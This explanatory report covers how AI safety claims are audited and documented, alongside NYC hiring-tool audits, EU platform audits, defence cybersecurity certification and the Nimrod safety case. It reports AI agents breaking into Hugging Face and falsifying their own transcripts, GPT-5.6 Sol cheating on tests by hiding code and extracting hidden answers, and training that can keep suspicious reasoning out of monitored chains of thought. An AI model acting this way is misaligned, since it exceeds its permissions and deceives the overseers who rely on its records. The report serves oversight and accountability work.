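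A completed checklist is a set of written assurances, so METR looked for ways to test it. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, presumably so that they could object to any they knew were wrong. It also arranged to interview employees who had not read the answers and compare their accounts with them. By publication it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is weak evidence about a company with many teams.

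METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Developers often monitor a model by reading its "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to keep suspicious reasoning out of it. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been sincere, but an auditor who accepted it without asking for details would have relied on a mistake.

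METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. METR still agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed many of them, leaving 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version.

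Some later reviews covered documents that changed during the work. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It promised to publish another review if the final public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinion. Anthropic gave METR similar evidence to the year before: five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of another Anthropic report's section on the risks of automating AI research, with an appendix on the differences. A reader can therefore tell which text METR endorsed, just as a reader of M's audit can tell which filter the auditor examined.

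#### Following procedures and keeping risk low

These reviews assessed whether a risk was low. An audit can instead check whether a company followed its procedures, which is the main question for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. For M, an auditor could use dated records to determine whether the team set the limit before the test and whether the right manager approved the release.

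Good answers would not show that M is safe. If users sent M a million requests a month for help with cyberattacks, 600 would succeed at a rate of 0.6 in 1,000, even though the developer had stayed within its limit. Conversely, a manager who signed the approval a day late would have broken the procedure without making M more dangerous.

Judging the level of risk takes more than records. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models. Another expert could read the same files and be less reassured. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety claims and compare their practices with regulations, the industry's best practice and the companies' own policies. One of their sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the company followed its "release gate", the checks it requires before launch. A reader would still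 need to know whether those checks were strict enough.

### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Redwood Research describes how their evidence grew from one visit to the next, and how much the gaps in the early evidence had mattered.

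On the first visit, in late July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from a message board the agents had used to communicate. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a fuller set of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, but the entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

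OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. On the second visit, in early August, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from their set. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, much as the investigators had proposed. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. The search found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and a likely author for 6 more. The investigators concluded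 that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July.

This was the same method as working from M's server logs to the report. The investigators could use it because they had two sets of records of the same events and could check one for anything missing from the other.

The fuller set also changed the findings. The investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. Other limits remained:

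- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search the systems themselves.
- They could not put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
- There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught errors in its work, expected that there were others, and could not exclude that it had misled them.

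The terms of the investigation also limited its findings. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in extended or whether similar incidents had occurred. A court will therefore need other records to test OpenAI's statements about its monitoring, which California calls misleading. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

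### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Companies usually pay their financial auditors, who may then hesitate to upset a large client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures of this kind. They propose that AI auditors disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

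METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models. It used about $400,000 worth of this access in the Hugging Face investigation, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

An unpaid reviewer may still depend on a company's goodwill. In the same report, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This problem is hard to avoid while developers can choose their reviewers and decline to invite them back. Giving a regulator the power to approve or remove the reviewer, as the FTC has over Facebook's assessor, would reduce the pressure.

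METR's terms for publishing its work have varied:

- **The 2025 review of Anthropic's report.** Anthropic could check the text for confidential information before publication. It made no changes.
- **The Hugging Face investigation.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work.
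- **An industry-wide report on risks in early 2026.** The companies had no right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement, but adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

A right to redact does less damage if readers can see where the company used it. In 2025 Anthropic marked each redaction in its public report. METR, which had read the hidden passages, wrote that the redactions were reasonable on balance and identified the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

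### Confidentiality and secure access

As in investigations, security and trade secrets are the main reasons for limiting what outsiders see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both, and treats details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls may restrict who sees certain material, and that an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another.

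Their solution is to control how auditors handle the material:

- Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored computers that the company issues.
- The company can show the most sensitive files to only a few members of the audit team.
- Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.
- Auditors can run their tests in a closed environment from which they can't remove secrets and in which the company can't watch the tests.

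The last measure protects the company's secrets. It also keeps the tests secret from the company, as does the European Commission's power to have logging switched off. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for tests that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Some disputes will remain, and Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle them quickly. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst about what the company withheld. M's developer could then withhold its answers, but it could not expect a favourable report.

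### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord that month, which includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in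 the company they evaluate.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

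METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators described as "independent" can therefore work under quite different terms, even with the same company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four assessors. Their tasks differ, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains:

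- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months on this.
- **METR** will assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, as well as monitoring. It will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
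- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

OpenAI says that assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),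 Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet the promise.

The limits on contact with staff may matter most. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. At M's developer, an engineer who knew about the unreported run on 5 March might keep quiet if the auditor had to tell the company before discussing it with them.

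OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can report if OpenAI refuses such requests.

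## What existing audit and documentation regimes have found and missed

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so nobody can yet tell how well they will work. Similar rules in other fields have a longer record. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, and the EU requires them of large online platforms. The US Defense Department is replacing contractors' own statements about cybersecurity with outside certification. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for an aircraft that caught fire in mid-air in 2006.

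### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such a tool for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

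The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives the women an "impact ratio" of 0.9. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

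The audit has no minimum passing ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws.

The city's rules also leave much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor or a standards body has to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

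#### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

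We can't conclude that some 95% of the employers broke the law, mainly because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its software. There are also simpler innocent explanations. At the time, 124 of them had no open jobs in the city, and employers may send notices by email instead of posting them.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's definition, a tool does so if the employer:

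- relies on its score alone;
- gives the score more weight than any other factor;
- or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two companies could therefore run identical software, and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it but gives its score slightly less weight than the interview, does not know about the law, or has an unfavourable audit that it decided not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and it meant they could count only the employers that had complied.

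Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law has no formal procedure for challenging that answer.

#### What the published audits left out

The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. This could reflect fair software or selective publication. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search for reports began.

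Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the law gives employers a reason to hide them. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year at the top daily penalty, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators win a case that costs the employer far more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, but others can check the results because the team published its data and code.

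In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because an audit with 20 ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one of them is low.

The most common weakness was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave them out of the ratios. Suppose another 100 people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected every one, it would have advanced 90 of 300 women, or 30%, and the impact ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.9.

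Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed even less about the tool. An auditor may use "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants for a meaningful calculation, and the city has not set requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. This is equivalent to an auditor of M making up the 10,000 answers.

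The city also lets employers that use the same tool pool their data for an audit, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own data. But employers often set different cut-off scores, so a tool that passes similar shares of men and women at one company may not do so at another. Readers of an audit often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

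The audits also contained simpler errors, such as tables in which the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. For the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 successors from 2024.

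Publishing the figures let outsiders recalculate a rate and notice how many applicants were missing. They could not have done either if the law had required only a certificate that an auditor had tested the tool.

#### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

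The city department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They reported that the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company might have broken the law.

Otherwise the department waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling it about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether the helpline was passing them on. Even a helpline that passed on every complaint might not have brought in many, because applicants seldom know how much weight the employer gave to a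 score.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to interview employers where appropriate and have them demonstrate their tools, which would help it judge employers' claims that the law did not apply to them. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

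### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to decide that a rule does not apply to them. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The list is public, so anyone can see whose report is missing.

The auditor examines whether the company has met the Act's requirements, such as those on illegal content and advertising, and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine something or could not reach an opinion, the report must explain why. The report should therefore disclose any gap in the evidence, whereas in New York an employer can leave the public without a report.

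A company that receives an audit opinion other than positive has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so. It must also send the audit report to the Commission and publish a version of it. The Commission must investigate and reach its own decision before it can fine the company, and a negative opinion does not itself establish that the company broke the law.

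*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that American and European laws require AI audits but are often vague about what an audit involves. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against the risks they create. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform published its risk assessment on time, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether its measures were reasonable.

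### Cybersecurity at US defence contractors

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, must meet 110 security requirements to protect it. For years the Defense Department largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. Its inspector general examined a group of them in 2019 and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place.

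Since late 2020, contractors have had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and file the score with the department. A score is more specific than a statement of compliance, but it is still largely a written assurance because the company does the scoring.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds an outside check. For many contracts that involve such information, an accredited assessor must examine the company's systems every three years, and a senior official must affirm each year that the company still complies. Contractors with less sensitive work may continue to assess themselves.

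The department began writing these conditions into new contracts on 10 November 2025. It started mainly with self-assessments and scheduled wider use of outside certification for a year later. A contractor without a required certificate cannot win the contract, whereas a New York employer can keep hiring while the city determines whether it needed an audit. The contractor therefore has the same reason to satisfy its assessor as a licence applicant has to satisfy a regulator.

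### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, which summarizes the official inquiry. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, told a nuclear industry audience that the fire was in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic system to put it out.

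A safety case is supposed to identify such a combination of fuel and heat before it causes an accident. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced one for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, concluded that the accident was avoidable. It called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

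Much of the work was unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reprints the Review's summary, reports that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Nobody had properly assessed hazard H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipes. The Review found that BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task, and that both accepted the work without adequate checks.

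The equivalent for M would be a folder with a cover sheet that read "evaluation complete" when the team had not yet judged 4,000 of the 10,000 answers. An official who checked only that the folder existed would miss the problem, and would have to open it and count the empty cells to find it.

The Review explained that the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document that belief, not to test it. In a speech published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave added that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm because people had grown used to them. He also cited budget cuts, upheaval within the ministry and the outsourcing of the safety case.

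*MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009) records the ministry's apology to the families. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ as saying it would seek to learn from the report. BAE's reply is fair as to where the fuel came from, since the inquiry could identify only the most likely source. But it does not answer the criticism of the safety case, which should have assessed the danger from the hot pipes whichever leak reached them.

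The Review recommended an independent authority to oversee the safety of military aircraft, and the ministry set one up in 2010. The Review also recommended that safety cases be shorter and come from the people who run the aircraft, with less reliance on outside contractors. It proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety.

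A better safety case could have saved XV230 only if somebody had acted on it, for instance by changing the pipes or stopping mid-air refuelling. A single accident also cannot show how often safety cases prevent harm, because people rarely investigate accidents that were avoided.

### Who checks the checkers

In New York and in the Nimrod case, a reader could have found many of the failures in the documents. The Comptroller's staff found more problems in the published audits than the city department did, though they had no better access to them. The people who signed off the Nimrod work had a hazard list that showed where it was incomplete.

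An outside audit therefore helps only if the auditor does the work and someone with the power to reject a poor audit reads the result. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could repeat a sample of audits each year, much as the Comptroller's staff repeated the city's reviews.

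Illinois has avoided some of New York City's problems. Its developers must send their audit reports to two state bodies, so finding them will not require a search like the one 155 students made in New York City. The law also applies above set amounts of computing power and revenue, which are less open to dispute than New York City's "substantially assists" test. But outsiders often cannot measure how much computing power a developer used. If a company near the threshold files no audit, the state may have to demand its training records to determine whether one was required.

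None of this shows that audits reduce harm. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether Local Law 144 had made hiring in New York fairer, because they did not know which employers used the software or what the unpublished audits had found.

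## What the record of a safety evaluation must contain

A safety evaluation can give different results for the same model if the testers change the prompts, the filters or the rule for judging answers. The figure for M, 6 in 10,000, depends on about a dozen such choices. Readers can't interpret the figure without knowing those choices, so the record has to include them along with the result.

### From the plan to the reported number

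#### Planning the test

The plan should name the threat. "Help with cyberattacks" could mean helping a teenager write ransomware or helping an experienced hacker find a new flaw in a bank's software, and testing for each requires different requests. Suppose 8,000 of M's 10,000 test requests are crude demands such as "hack my neighbour's phone", which M easily refuses. The other 2,000 are detailed technical requests of the kind a real attacker would send, and all 10 true cases of compliance are among them. M then complies with 5 in 1,000 of the requests that matter most, which is five times the limit.

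The plan should also contain the pass mark and the date the team set it. M's team set its limit on 2 March, a week before the test. Without the date, a reader could not rule out that the team had first planned a limit of 1 in 2,000 and relaxed it after seeing the result. M would have failed that stricter limit even on the team's own count.

#### Running the test

The record should identify the checkpoint and state which safeguards were on. Suppose M complied with 300 of the 10,000 requests when the team switched the filters off. That rate, 30 in 1,000, indicates what someone who stole the weights might get from M, while the rate with filters, 0.6 in 1,000, describes what ordinary users can get. A reader who sees only the lower rate might think M itself refuses almost everything, when the filters stop most of the harmful responses it would otherwise give.

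The team should keep the exact prompts, including any standing instructions the model receives before the user's request, and a list of the tools the model could use, such as a web browser. It should also describe its *elicitation*, meaning its use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability in a test. In a test of safeguards like M's, elicitation includes trying to get around them. If the team only made plain requests, it did not learn how M responds when a user claims to teach a security course. The record should also state how long the team tried, because failing to get M to comply after three months is much stronger evidence than failing after an afternoon, which shows little.

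The number of attempts matters because attackers can repeat a request. M's team sent each request once. If M had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying each time, regardless of earlier refusals, an attacker who sent a request ten times would succeed about 1% of the time.

The team should save every answer in full and list every run, giving the reason for any run it leaves out. The unreported run of 5 March had 14 cases of compliance. If that run was valid, the two runs together contain 24 cases in 20,000, or 1.2 in 1,000.

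#### Scoring the answers

The record should include the rule for judging answers, who or what applied it, and an estimate of how often the judgments were wrong. Small error rates matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. If the team had used an AI model to grade M's answers and it was right 99.9% of the time, it would have made about 10 mistakes in 10,000 answers, as many as there were true cases of compliance. Depending on which answers it misjudged, the team could have reported anything from 0 to 20 cases. To estimate the AI grader's error rate, the team would need people to grade some of the same answers, including many apparent refusals, without seeing the AI's verdicts.

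#### Reporting the result and the decision

With the four misjudged answers corrected, M complied with 10 of 10,000 requests. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. This interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for grading mistakes or for differences between the test requests and those attackers send.

Finally, the record should show who decided to release the model, when, on what evidence and over whose objections. If M's manager had approved the release on 8 March, the day before the test began, the result could not have influenced the decision.

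### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). The estimates differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

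| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range | What a reader might conclude from this number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can often complete nearly two weeks of human work |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | It can often complete nearly seven weeks of human work |

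The comparisons in the first row and the seven weeks in the last row come from Transformer. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have had no reason to worry about a leap in ability, and might not have learned that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The 270-hour figure alone might have led a reader to think that OpenAI had built a system able to carry out long research projects on its own.

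The estimates diverge so much because few tasks are long enough to show where the model starts to fail. If METR counts the cheating as success, the model does well even on long tasks, and METR has to extrapolate far beyond them to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed only half the time. If METR leaves the cheating out, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

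None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. A company that wants working software would count cheating as failure. But that score is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut because it was easier. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI.

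This case adds two requirements for the record. The developer should label each suspected instance of cheating and keep the transcript so that somebody else can rescore it. It should also keep the exact wording of the instructions, because METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats. The labels would still cover only the cheating that the testers noticed, and any they missed would count as honest success under all three methods.

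OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Readers also need to know about such terms, because they affect what an evaluator can report.

### When the test itself is faulty

A developer can document every step perfectly and still get a misleading score from a bad test. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two widely used coding tests, one of which it had used to track abilities covered by its safety framework.

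SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and removed those with obvious faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In some, the hidden tests checked for details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In others, the tests also checked whether bugs that the description left out had been fixed.

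The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 struggled with, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, helped in at least one case by its memory of a later version of the software. The faulty tests made models look worse than they were and the leaked answers made them look better, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone how far the two errors cancelled out.

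OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

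An independent programmer also reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes.

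The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. It might have passed some of the broken tasks because their tests were too lenient, which was the most common fault the human reviewers found.

A test of refusals can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose a software error had garbled 3,000 of M's requests, and M declined them because it could not read them. M's true rate on the other 7,000 would be 10 in 7,000, or about 1.4 in 1,000. The team should therefore have someone else check a sample of the test items, and record who checked them, how many they checked and what they found.

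### Standards for reports and logs

The model card, which dates from 2019, is the best-known template for describing AI models. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated section for safety evaluations. Newer standards try to fill that gap. Some specify what a published report should contain, and others specify the file that a computer saves during the test.

#### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers tests of whether a model knows enough to help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria deal with the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with human performance, and interpretation.

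A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its full requirement. For the pass mark, the minimum is to state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. The full requirement is to give the specific scores that would indicate either, explain them briefly, and say whether the developer chose them before or after the test.

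Under the grading criteria, a developer that uses human graders must give their qualifications and say whether they knew which answers came from a model. A developer that uses an AI grader must name the model and say whether it checked the grades against those of human experts or another AI grader. These details matter because AI graders have graded models from their own family more generously, as McCaslin and colleagues note.

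STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a clear report of a poor test could earn full marks. The first version does not fully cover studies in which people try to carry out a task with a model's help, or open-ended attempts by experts to find a model's weaknesses. It also does not require a developer to keep the answers.

#### Inspect logs

Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for running evaluations, saves a log for every test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the contents, which include:

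- the model's name and settings, and the identifiers of the test items;
- the exact version of the test's code, and whether anybody had changed the code without saving a new version;
- limits on time, cost and the length of the model's work;
- the conversation, final answer and score for each item;
- errors, repeated attempts and any changes to the settings during the run.

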